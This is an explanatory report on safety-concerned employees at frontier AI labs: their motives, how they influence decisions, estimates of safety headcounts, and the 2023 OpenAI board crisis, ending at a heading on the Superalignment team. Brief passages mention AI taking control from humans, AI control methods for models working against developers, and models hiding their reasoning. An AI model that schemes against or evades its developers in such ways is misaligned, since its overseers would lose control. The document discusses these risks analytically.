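# Safety-concerned staff inside frontier AI labs and their influence on what the labs do

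## Why safety-concerned people work at AI labs, and how they might influence them

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Some of their employees think that AI could kill everyone or permanently take control of the world from humans, and many of them say they work at a lab to make that less likely. Whether they succeed matters to governments, campaigners and people choosing a career.

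Some senior staff at AI labs also fear that AI could cause human extinction. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. In September 2026 he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, told Fortune (2026) only that the odds of extinction are "not zero". She had signed a 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside that of nuclear war. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run OpenAI and Anthropic, signed it too.

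These estimates are imprecise. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) pointed out that inside a lab, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. It also noted that some critics think the labs are hyping their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would suit the dominant companies. That explanation fits executives' public remarks better than what staff say in private. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who interviewed lab researchers at length and off the record, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026 that almost all of them had no idea what advice to give an ordinary 17-year-old and thought it a scary time to be one. Their answers were more about jobs than extinction, so they are some evidence that the industry's worries in general are sincere, but little evidence for Hubinger's figure.

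As Fortune (2026) summarised their reasoning, the labs build the technology anyway because they believe no rival would act as responsibly, so the world is safer if they get there first. Individual employees often reason more narrowly. In November 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith moved from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, to Anthropic to help design the character of its model Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he gave a double-digit probability that the technology such companies are building will destroy humanity's entire future, and thought there was a serious chance that Anthropic itself would play an important part in that. He wrote that a wiser world would not allow any company to develop superintelligence on present knowledge. But he judged his own job separately from the company, arguing that even if Anthropic did more harm than good overall,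 which he doubted, a particular person's work there could still do good.

Other motives Sun found include optimism about what AI will bring, a belief that it is coming whatever anyone does, and a wish to stay out of the "permanent underclass" that some people in the industry expect automation to create. A few influential people she met in the wider AI scene did not much care whether humans stay in charge. The fact that someone works on AI and admits it is dangerous is therefore poor evidence that they are trying to make it safer.

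### Concern and job title

A safety-concerned person is someone who thinks advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and considers that when choosing or doing their work, whatever their job is. A safety role is a job whose main task is to reduce harm from AI models, for example by doing alignment research or testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Capability work is work that makes models more powerful or more widely used, including sales as well as engineering.

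A person can be concerned about safety without holding a safety role, or hold one without being concerned. Nick Joseph was Anthropic's head of training when the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours interviewed him in May 2024. He managed more than 40 people who trained Claude, which is plainly capability work. He had also left OpenAI with the group that founded Anthropic, and in the interview he explained and defended the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules on which safeguards a model needs once it has certain dangerous capabilities.

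People can also hold safety roles without being concerned about safety, though they are harder to identify because applicants don't admit indifference. An engineer might build filters against misuse for the salary and never think about catastrophe. Lab safety jobs pay well and carry prestige. When someone about to join a lab's safety team published a long list of considerations titled *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety at a frontier AI lab*, a commenter replied that the main reason to take such a job is that it offers more money and status than working elsewhere, not altruism. A lab can therefore double its safety team without gaining anyone who would object to a launch, and the person who does object may work on model training.

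Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports a survey in which about 3% of AI researchers named existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival, as their greatest worry about AI. The share was much the same in industry as in universities. A larger group worried most about keeping control of future systems. The question misses researchers who worry about existential risk but worry more about something else, so 3% is probably too low a count of the safety-concerned. Still, the result suggests that a lab hiring AI researchers at random would not end up with a mostly safety-concerned staff.

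### Routes of influence

Safety-concerned staff can influence a lab most directly through their own work. For example, a researcher might devise a better test for dangerous behaviour, which the lab then applies to the models it trains. An outsider with the same idea needs somebody at the lab to read the paper, think it good enough to change course, and build it in. *Reasons for and against* points out that an insider has a manager whose job is to persuade the people who decide, but warns that this does not always work. Insiders also get access to unreleased models and much more computing power. Outsiders still contribute a good deal. The nonprofit Redwood Research, for instance, developed AI control, a set of methods for using a model safely even if it is working against its developers, which labs later adopted.

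Labs most readily adopt safety work that they would have wanted anyway. For example, a model that reliably follows instructions is both safer and a better product. Staff have a stronger influence when they get a lab to do something its business does not call for, and technical work alone rarely forces a lab to do that.

Safety-concerned people can influence a lab through formal power, meaning a position that lets them make or block decisions, such as a board seat, a vote on whether to release a model, or the authority to stop a training run. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined its board and safety committee in September 2026. If anyone builds superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects humans to "permanently lose control of it", as Axios quoted him. As a director, he has a vote that researchers don't have. How much that vote matters depends on how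 many other directors vote the same way, what information the board receives, and who can remove directors.

Most employees have no such seat, and must either speak up or leave. The economist Albert Hirschman named these responses "voice" and "exit" in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970), and the terms are still used. When a firm, an organisation or a country goes wrong, its members can leave, or they can stay and try to put things right. Loyal members are slower to leave and more willing to push for change.

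Staff at a lab can voice concerns in ways that range from a sceptical comment on an internal document to a petition or a refusal to work on a project. How much they can say in public depends partly on the terms they agree with the lab. Before he started at Anthropic, Carlsmith agreed that the company would have to approve what he published about his work there, but that he could write freely about everything else if he made clear that he spoke only for himself. He still expected some friction from informal social pressure and from the way readers treat a company employee's opinions.

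Employees can have more influence if they might leave, because a lab has a reason to listen to someone it would struggle to replace. Very few people can build frontier AI, which is why Sun thinks their personal beliefs matter so much. But the threat to leave has to be believable, and a lab can more easily ignore an employee whose savings consist of its unsold shares. Carlsmith planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave and could bear a fall in the value of Anthropic's shares.

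Easy exit can also weaken voice, and this part of Hirschman's argument is the most relevant to the labs. He had noticed that some organisations, including Nigeria's railways and some public schools, lost customers without improving. The customers who cared most about quality left for alternatives. Their departure did too little damage to force a change, and it removed the people who would have complained loudest, so voice was, in his phrase, "fatally weakened". Worried lab researchers also have plenty of alternatives, in rival companies, nonprofits, government institutes and start-ups. If those who would argue hardest leave at the first serious disagreement, the lab keeps the staff least inclined to argue, and its next risky decision meets less resistance.

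The influence of a departure depends largely on how the person leaves. Hirschman contrasted immigrants, who lose interest in the place they left, with émigrés, who keep fighting it from abroad, and he thought a spectacular enough exit comes close to being voice. A researcher who quietly leaves for a better offer deprives the lab of one person's labour, but one who resigns and publishes the reasons also gives journalists, legislators and former colleagues material they can use.

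Hirschman's reasoning also applies outside the labs. He observed that a ruling class can become more secure by recruiting the most talented people from below, because the rest lose their most likely leaders. A lab that hires its most capable critics may benefit similarly, even if it doesn't intend to. Carlsmith granted that Anthropic might already be absorbing too much of the AI safety field's talent, and that this could make people less willing to speak out against the company.

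Hiring is the slowest route to influence. Each concerned person who joins makes it a little more normal to raise a worry in a meeting, and current employees interview applicants. *Reasons for and against* suggests that people's views tend to drift towards the median of those they talk to every day. Recruitment can move that median in either direction. The same writer thought that the typical lab employee might well be less scared of future systems than a newcomer from the safety community, in which case newcomers' views may change more than their colleagues' do. Stigma also affects who applies. In parts of Silicon Valley "doomer" has become an insult, and Sun believes this keeps impressionable young people away from cautious work, although technical safety research has suffered less than other kinds.

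### Telling influence from agreement

Safety-concerned people work disproportionately at labs whose founders already share their concern, especially Anthropic. If such a lab delays a new model, the staff may not be the cause, because the founders might have delayed it even with quite different employees. The founders' beliefs would then explain both the delay and the makeup of the staff, and the two would occur together even if the staff had no influence. This is a selection effect, a difference between groups that comes from who joins, stays or leaves.

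Staff influence is hard to separate from leaders' own concern about safety. Axios quoted Samuel Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on supervising very capable AI, as saying that in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." This is one insider's impression of AI developers, and even if it is right, it could have several explanations. The earliest recruits may have joined because they were worried and then risen with the company. Senior people may see more of the unreleased models. Or worried staff may have persuaded their superiors, which is the only one of these explanations that involves influence from below. If leaders were more worried than their juniors from the start, they could have made cautious decisions without pressure from staff.

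Labs also have commercial reasons for caution, since a model that misbehaves can drive away customers and lead to lawsuits. Even a company where nobody had thought about extinction would want to avoid both, so caution alone doesn't show that safety-concerned staff have influence. When a lab takes a dangerous step over their objections, they may still have had some influence, because the lab might have taken a worse step without them.

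To show that employees changed a lab, one has to establish what the staff wanted, what means they had, what the company did, and what it would probably have done anyway. Unless the staff's aims were on record before the outcome, almost any outcome can be called a success. Their means matter because a petition and a board vote may support the same decision when only the vote had the power to bring it about. The company's conduct has to be checked against its announcements, since a lab can promise a safeguard and later narrow it.

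The hardest thing to establish is what the company would have done anyway, because nobody can observe the same lab with different staff. It is some evidence of influence if a lab drops an announced plan soon after its staff object, or if a rival with few concerned employees faces the same choice and decides differently. Carlsmith was wary of any hope that relied on Anthropic doing good at significant expense to its commercial success. If companies do seldom make such sacrifices, an expensive concession is better evidence of pressure than an inexpensive one, which the lab might have made for the publicity. Even an expensive concession could still be the founders' own choice.

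Carlsmith found the AI industry more worrying when he imagined it without Anthropic, but he added that the exercise requires imagining what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. Individual careers raise a similar difficulty, because if one safety researcher turns a job down, the lab will usually hire another. The replacement effect is the difference between what a person does in a job and what the person hired instead would have done. With many good applicants, it may be small for the research itself, but it may be much larger when someone has to refuse an order that the next candidate would have followed.

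Public evidence on all this is skewed, because outsiders usually don't hear about an employee who talks a manager out of a bad idea, while one who fails may resign and publicly explain why. The known episodes therefore probably involve more open conflict and less successful persuasion than ordinary working life at a lab.

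## How many safety researchers work inside the labs and how many outside

How much safety-concerned staff can change at a lab depends partly on how many of them work there. Organisation charts don't show who is concerned about safety, so people who have tried to count these staff have counted safety roles instead. Readers often confuse two ratios based on these counts: the share of the world's AI safety researchers who work for a frontier lab, and the share of a lab's employees who do safety work.

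A lab's share of the world's safety researchers can differ greatly from the share of its own staff who work on safety. If a lab of 5,000 people employed 200 of the world's 500 safety researchers, it would have 40% of the field, but they would make up only 4% of its workforce. The 40% is more relevant to the fear that labs are hiring away their potential critics, and the 4% to the suspicion that a lab spends less on safety than its public statements suggest.

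### The labs' share of the field

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (Stephen McAleese, 2025) estimated that the equivalent of 604 people were working full-time on technical AI safety in September 2025. Technical safety covers alignment, tests for dangerous abilities, and interpretability, the study of how models work internally. McAleese estimated that the equivalent of about 500 more were working full-time on non-technical areas such as policy and advocacy. His estimates for 2022 were 300 technical and 100 non-technical.

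Of the 604, he placed 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, a total of 90, or 15% of the technical field. The British government's AI Security Institute had 50, more than any lab. METR, a nonprofit that tests what models can do, had 31, and Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, had 29. The university groups on the list had about 130 in total, so by this count more people worked on technical safety at universities than at the four labs combined.

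McAleese found organisations through Google searches and an AI research tool. He checked each one's website, team page, LinkedIn presence and publications, then made what he called an intuitive guess at its number of full-time equivalent staff (FTEs). These guesses could be far off. A reader noticed that an early version listed Apart Research, which runs research hackathons, twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. The corrected list has a single entry of 30, a reduction of 20 FTEs, which is more than his entire estimate for OpenAI.

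Several readers thought McAleese's lab figures were too low. One was surprised at how few technical safety researchers he gave Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and another believed that DeepMind's safety team already had more than 40 people. McAleese replied that he had worked from the labs' research agendas and published output, and had included only teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability. He accepted that he might be underestimating labs that were growing quickly. He also said that his method would miss people who work on safety only some of the time, and that a lab could have many of them.

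Raising the estimate for DeepMind from 30 to 40 would increase the labs' share only from 15% to 16%, and doubling the estimates for all four labs would increase it to 26%. The outside figures also look low. McAleese counted 10 researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university research centre, but someone there said the number was closer to 18. An academic who works on technical safety pointed out that the count left out many researchers like him, who don't belong to organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. If McAleese missed people at the same rate everywhere, the field is larger than he thought but the labs' share is still 15%.

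Another reader inferred that McAleese was probably still missing between a third and a half of the field, because his figures for past years had gone up each time he revised them. This inference is weaker than it looks, because McAleese had changed his model as well as his data, and much of the increase comes from a new assumption that every organisation has had its present size since it was founded. Google DeepMind, for example, counts for 30 safety FTEs in 2010, when it was a new start-up.

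The same assumption also lowers McAleese's estimate of growth in technical FTEs, 21% a year, because overstating their number in the early years makes later growth look slower than it was. One commenter compared the 21% with a rate of perhaps 30 to 40% for capabilities researchers and concluded that safety was falling behind. That may be true, but McAleese's figures aren't enough to establish it.

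### Safety's share of lab staff

The best-known figure for the share of lab staff who work on safety comes from a newspaper column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, March 2026). Parmy Olson argued that spending on safety roles looked negligible beside spending on more powerful systems, based on what she called "a rough estimate" of how the companies were staffed. *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's short commentary on the column, reports her result as roughly 373 people working full-time on safety out of more than 11,000 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4%.

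Mentat objected that the tally doesn't define "safety", which could mean alignment research, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), policy writing, or trust and safety work (dealing with users who break the rules). The average also hides large differences between companies. Mentat cited reports of about 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

It is hard to decide which jobs count as safety research. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* that in July 2026 Anthropic was recruiting analysts to stop its models from helping anyone build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Such an analyst plainly works on catastrophic risk, but McAleese, who was looking for technical research teams, would probably have missed the post. Alignment researchers, by contrast, could be overcounted. According to Anthropic's *Alignment* page,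 the alignment team also develops Claude's persona, which is part of what customers pay for, so a strict counter might include only some of that team's hours.

The 11,000 should be read as carefully as the 373, because it includes salespeople, lawyers and recruiters as well as researchers. Olson's column *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees* (2026), published six weeks before her tally, put OpenAI's staff at twice Anthropic's. Those two companies would then account for about 6,000 of the 11,000. If a lab hires a thousand salespeople, the share of its staff working on safety falls even if every safety researcher stays and the research budget doesn't change. The ratio of safety researchers to capabilities researchers would be a better measure of a lab's technical priorities, but it can't be calculated from Olson's total.

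Lab workforces are also growing so fast that any such share soon goes out of date. In 2023 The Information reported that Anthropic had grown from 85 employees to 300 within the year, and OpenAI from 375 to 770. By 30 September 2026 Anthropic had about 5,300, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which cites the company's registration filing. If Anthropic had added no safety staff after February, their share of its workforce would have fallen by more than 60% in eight months. Anthropic was hiring for safety roles, so any drop must have been smaller.

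Headcount is becoming a worse measure of effort. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) found that by August 2026 AI agents were doing six hours of interactive work at the company for every hour its employees worked. A small safety team with plenty of agents may now run more experiments than a much larger one could in 2024. But people remain the bottleneck because they have to check what the agents produce. Wilmers and colleagues calculated that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. And because a lab has no reason to worry that its agents will resign, the number of people still affects how much pressure staff can exert by speaking up or leaving.

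### From 15% to 42%

Olson's figure of 373 safety researchers inside the labs is about four times McAleese's 90. Replacing his figure with hers, while keeping his 514 FTEs outside the labs, raises the total to 887 and the labs' share from 15% to 42%. A percentage quoted without its source could therefore mislead readers about how much of the field works inside the labs.

Most of the gap must come from what each author counted as safety work. OpenAI is the clearest case. McAleese's list gave it 15 FTEs, a year after a wave of departures from its safety teams, while the reports that Mentat cited gave it about 200. The choice of companies explains little of the gap, because McAleese included Meta and left out xAI, Olson did the reverse, and neither company has more than a handful of safety staff in these sources. Six months of hiring doesn't explain much either, since at McAleese's growth rate,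 90 people in September 2025 would have become about 99 by March 2026.

This makes the 42% suspect, because it compares a broad count inside the labs with a narrow one outside them. If Olson's 373 includes policy staff and people who handle misuse, the outside total should also include policy staff. McAleese's non-technical list has about 480 FTEs after subtracting the 20 at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Adding those 480 to the outside total lowers the labs' share to 27%.

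| Safety staff at the labs | Safety staff elsewhere | Labs' share |
|---|---|---|
| 90 (McAleese) | 514, technical only | 15% |
| 180 (McAleese, doubled) | 514, technical only | 26% |
| 373 (Olson) | 994, technical and non-technical | 27% |
| 373 (Olson) | 514, technical only | 42% |

A quarter is a reasonable but rough guess for early 2026. The non-technical list may overcount. McAleese put Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence down for 25 FTEs, but a researcher there thought that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the governance of very powerful AI. *Safety Research & Resources*, an online overview of the field, cites a much larger estimate from 80,000 Hours, that "several thousand people" work on major AI risks once researchers at labs and universities are included. If the true figure were 3,000, Olson's 373 would be 12% of it.

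In all of these counts, most of the field works outside the labs, though insiders have more direct influence on how models are trained. The counts also leave out concerned people in other jobs, and there are evidently many of them. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking for help to slow AI development, about three times as many as Olson found in safety roles.

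### Publications and job adverts

Research output also indicates a lab's priorities, without the need to guess who works on what. An analysis from January 2026 used one of Google's Gemini models to classify 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index by title as safety, capabilities or other. The safety share had fallen markedly over the years at Anthropic and risen at OpenAI, and it seemed to be rising slightly at DeepMind. The analyst concluded that people who judged Anthropic and OpenAI by their current output alone might rank them equal, and that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from its output in 2023.

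Readers quickly showed that this conclusion rests on poor data. Anthropic puts many of its safety results on a separate alignment blog that the analysis hadn't covered, including work on whether models hide their reasoning and on how to detect lies. The analyst agreed that a second version would have to include them. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of AI work in the natural sciences, which lowers its safety percentage but has no bearing on how it treats its chatbots.

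A more basic problem is that labs don't publish most of their research on making frontier models stronger. They are more likely to publish safety results, which reveal less to competitors and improve a lab's reputation. In late 2026, Anthropic's *Research* page listed 232 posts across seven teams. Of these, 53% were from three teams: alignment (50), the team that stress-tests models for dangerous abilities (39) and interpretability (35). The page includes almost none of the work that made Claude more capable, so this percentage cannot be used to estimate how much of Anthropic's research effort goes to safety.

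Job adverts are less selective, since a lab has to advertise most of the posts it wants to fill, including those it would rather competitors didn't notice. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) went through the labs' open roles in early March 2026 for the research group Epoch AI. Research of all kinds made up 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Sales and related work was the largest category at both, having grown within a year from 17% to 31% of openings at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI.

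Safety research is only part of that 12% and 7%. OpenAI had 21 openings for work on its own chips, which Denain and Hutcheson put at 3% of its listings. That implies about 700 openings, roughly 50 of them in research, so the company was advertising nearly half as many chip jobs as research jobs.

They warned that adverts show the roles a company wants to fill, not the staff it has. One listing for a research engineer might lead to ten hires or none. Some safety jobs, such as those of the weapons analysts at Anthropic, may also fall outside research. Still, the adverts fit with Olson's low percentage and suggest a reason for it. The labs were becoming ordinary large companies with big sales forces, so safety's share of their staff could shrink without anyone deciding to cut it.

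### What draws researchers inside

Pay is an obvious attraction of working inside a lab. *OpenAI Fills Safety Job Listed at $555,000 With Anthropic Hire* (2026) concerns an unusually senior post, but Anthropic's accounts suggest that high pay is common. EconoTimes reported that the company spent $3.152 billion on personnel in the first half of 2026. That is almost $600,000 per person for half a year, even if divided among the 5,300 people it employed by the end of September, when its staff was larger than during those six months. The average probably includes shares, and a few very large packages could raise it well above what a typical safety researcher earns. Nonprofits and universities would struggle to pay even a fraction of that average.

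Outside researchers can't buy everything that insiders get, but for experiments on released models the gap is mostly a matter of budget. In *The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It*, Michael Parekh (2026) compared a 36-hour research run inside a lab with the most that a customer could do in the same time on a $200 monthly plan. The lab's run used 31 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), while the customer could use about 3 million. At list prices the larger run would cost around $1,250, which a funded nonprofit can afford from time to time. Experiments that train a large model cost far more.

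But outsiders can study unreleased models only if the lab allows it. Lab researchers' advantage here may be growing. Parekh was commenting on an Axios report of November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer thought their most capable internal models were safe to release, and that some wanted to keep future ones for internal use. If labs did that, outside researchers couldn't reach the systems most in need of study. A researcher who wanted to work on them would have a strong reason to take a lab job, even at lower pay.

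A lab's reputation also affects who joins. In May 2024, while safety researchers were leaving OpenAI, Lazzaro (2024) suggested in Fortune that growing distrust of the company might be helping rivals such as Anthropic to recruit. A reputation for taking safety seriously therefore has commercial value, since it attracts scarce researchers who can also do other work.

Some people who join the labs, like Carlsmith, come from posts with considerable independence. *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?* (2023) mentions that Sam Bowman, a computer science professor at New York University, had taken leave to work at Anthropic by 2023. McAleese lists Bowman's university research group, with five FTEs, as founded in 2022 and closed in 2024. He doesn't say why it closed or where its members went. But if a professor's group closes after such a move, the outside field loses a place that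 trained new researchers as well as the professor.

### Where trainees go

Most newcomers to technical safety now arrive through fellowships, in which an experienced researcher supervises their project for a few months. MATS, one of the best known, reports that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work in AI safety and that 10% founded a safety organisation. The share working in safety is also about 80% in alumni figures from several other programmes, though the person who compiled them gave reasons to doubt the number. It is probably lower for less prestigious programmes, especially short or remote ones.

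The 80% figure combines jobs at labs such as Anthropic with jobs at small nonprofits, so it doesn't show how many people went to labs. It also doesn't show how many would have entered the field anyway. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and people who are good enough to be selected would often have found another way in. MATS has published evidence that it does change careers, but it has an interest in reaching that conclusion.

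The number of trainees is now very large for the size of the field. An estimate from spring 2026 put the number of people finishing research fellowships that year at 2,000 to 2,500. Months earlier, McAleese had counted 604 technical FTEs worldwide. Unless the field has grown several times over since, most of those graduates can't have moved into the kind of full-time post he counted. Some will have taken part in more than one programme, and others will be students who go back to their degrees.

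Employers lack experienced people. Hiring managers at safety organisations say they have too few senior researchers to supervise beginners, so they look for candidates who can already work alone. The labs seem to be moving the same way. Wilmers and colleagues found that junior positions made up a shrinking share of Anthropic's technical hiring as its use of AI agents expanded, and that its hiring managers were giving more weight to autonomy and judgement than to technical expertise. Labs also want people skilled in information security, the protection of computer systems and secrets, which very few fellowships or other programmes teach. In one recent analysis, nearly half of the lab jobs on 80,000 Hours' job board called for it.

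## OpenAI, 2023 to 2024: the board's dismissal of Sam Altman and the departure of the safety team

In November 2023, OpenAI directors who worried about catastrophic risk dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, which is the strongest formal action a board can take. OpenAI also had a research team working on how to control superintelligence, and had publicly promised that work a fifth of its computing power. By the summer of 2024, Altman was back in charge, three of the four directors who had voted against him had lost their seats, and OpenAI had dissolved the team. One group of safety-concerned staff had already left by 2021 to found Anthropic, so those at OpenAI in 2023 had either stayed or joined later.

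### The board's power and who held it

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work people are paid for, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm to raise money from investors, but the nonprofit's board still governed the whole organisation. In its announcement of Altman's dismissal, OpenAI (2023) said that most directors were independent and that the independent directors held no shares. They could therefore put the mission before profit. The bylaws let a majority of the board remove any director without notice or a formal meeting.

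The board had nine members at the start of 2023, but three resigned during the year. That left Altman, president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University. Removing Altman now took four votes instead of five. Sutskever later testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but had not thought it feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

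Sutskever, Toner and McCauley were the safety-concerned directors. All three lost their seats in the crisis, and Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, described three members who did so as focused on AGI safety. D'Angelo, whose views are less clear, stayed on the board. The other three could not have dismissed Altman without his vote.

### Five days in November

Much of the inside account comes from testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Musk cofounded OpenAI and now owns the rival lab xAI. Toner testified that the move against Altman began when Sutskever confided his own concerns (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). The independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he wrote them a 52-page memo. On its first page he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives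 against one another. Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent it only to the independent directors, by a disappearing email, because he believed Altman would find a way to stop the discussions if he learned of them.

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever told Altman on a video call that the board had dismissed him, and the board announced it publicly within minutes. The directors said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications" with them, and that this had hindered their work. They made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman, but expected him to stay at the company. He resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed.

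On Saturday, Toner told the other directors about a proposal to merge with Anthropic, whose leaders would run the combined company. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea. He recalled that the others were more open to it, but Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended almost at once. Meanwhile, Murati was trying to bring Altman back. On Sunday the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming company Twitch. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, then offered Altman and Brockman a new AI laboratory of their own.

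By Monday most of the staff had signed a letter warning that they might resign and join Altman at Microsoft, which had promised jobs for all of them, unless the whole board resigned and reinstated him and Brockman. In the letter, quoted in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*, they called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI". More than 500 had signed when the letter became public. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) put the number at 747 out of 770 by the end of the day.

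Sutskever was among the signatories. Murati signed first, according to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article in the Chinese magazine 中国企业家杂志 based on Karen Hao's book about OpenAI. Late on Tuesday the board gave in, and Altman returned as chief executive. He did not get his board seat back, and he agreed to an outside investigation. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo remained, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and the economist Lawrence Summers.

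### Whether the dismissal was about safety

The directors did not accuse Altman of endangering anyone. Shear said they had not removed him over any specific disagreement about safety. In March 2024, the law firm that investigated the affair attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board that month.

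Some of Altman's alleged dishonesty concerned safety. Toner said in May 2024 that he had given the board inaccurate information about the few formal safety processes OpenAI had. Murati testified that Altman once wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board's pre-release review (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Sutskever's memo covered a similar dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, but he said under questioning that he had heard the story from Murati, had not checked it with the lawyer concerned, and did not know whether the model had gone through the review.

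Altman denied in court that he had been dishonest, and the jury decided for OpenAI, as KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reported. But the case concerned Musk's claim that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the jury did not have to decide whether the board had been right to dismiss Altman.

McCauley's testimony provides the most plausible link between candour and safety. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She also doubted that the nonprofit board was meaningfully overseeing the business at a time when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. Part-time directors depend on the chief executive for most of what they know. If they can't rely on what they hear about today's models, they are unlikely to notice when a later one is dangerous. On this view, the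 board had a safety reason to act even without identifying a particular hazard, but such a reason is very hard to explain to employees in a weekend.

### Why the staff took Altman's side

Employees had a lot of money at stake. Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy up to $1 billion of shares from employees and other holders, at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. If current employees had sold all of those shares, they would have received about $1.3 million each on average, but the real figure would have been lower because former employees and investors could sell too.

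The day after the dismissal, three former employees who had planned to sell shares told The Information that they now expected either no sale or a lower price. By that night the share sale looked safe again, because staff were working to bring Altman back. OpenAI's founders had made sure its independent directors had no financial interest in the company, but had done nothing similar for the employees the directors depended on.

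Some employees signed for reasons other than money. Sutskever, who held shares, testified that he had not worried about losing them and that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed. Some people evidently acted out of loyalty to Altman and Brockman, since the first researchers resigned before there was a letter to sign. Altman and Brockman also appealed to staff directly, and McCauley said the directors heard that the two were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Toner later said that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. Refusing to sign also becomes conspicuous once most of a company has signed, so the last few hundred signatures are weaker evidence of what employees thought than the first few hundred.

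The directors did little to win anyone over. They never published their evidence, and the signatories complained that the board had provided nothing in writing despite requests for specific facts. Altman testified at the trial that the board had offered little justification beyond a lack of candour, according to Quartz (2026). The directors had a long memo, but most of its screenshots had come from Murati, and publishing them would probably have exposed her as the source while she was running the company. Its claims were also open to challenge because Sutskever had not spoken to several of the people whose treatment he described. He later called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

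Executives told the board that OpenAI would collapse without Altman and that this would betray the mission. Toner made things worse by replying that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. Her reply was a defensible reading of the board's legal duty, which was to a charitable purpose and not to shareholders. But employees took it as confirmation that the people in charge might let their workplace fail, and they quoted it in their letter.

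Murati's change of side fits this fear of collapse. She had serious complaints about Altman and testified that he was "creating chaos" and was sometimes deceptive, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). But in June 2026 she said that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if he had not returned, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report on her appearance at a Bloomberg conference. Toner was more critical, saying that Murati waited to see which side would win without realising that the outcome depended on her.

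Safety staff signed too. Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing for the risks of AGI, testified that she signed only because she feared everyone would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought even less likely to care about safety, according to an account of her testimony on SarkariForms. By Monday evening, only 23 employees had not signed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, later estimated that about 30 had been working on AGI safety, so several of them must have signed even if all 23 who hadn't were from that group.

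Safety-concerned people were on both sides of the crisis. Safety-concerned directors dismissed Altman, and some safety-concerned employees helped to bring him back because they expected the alternative to be worse. The employees' letter said only that they "may choose to resign", so nobody knows how many would have left, but the directors could not risk finding out. A threat to leave is usually weak when a single researcher makes it, but this one was strong because almost the whole company made it together and had another employer ready to hire them.

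### The promise to the Superalignment team

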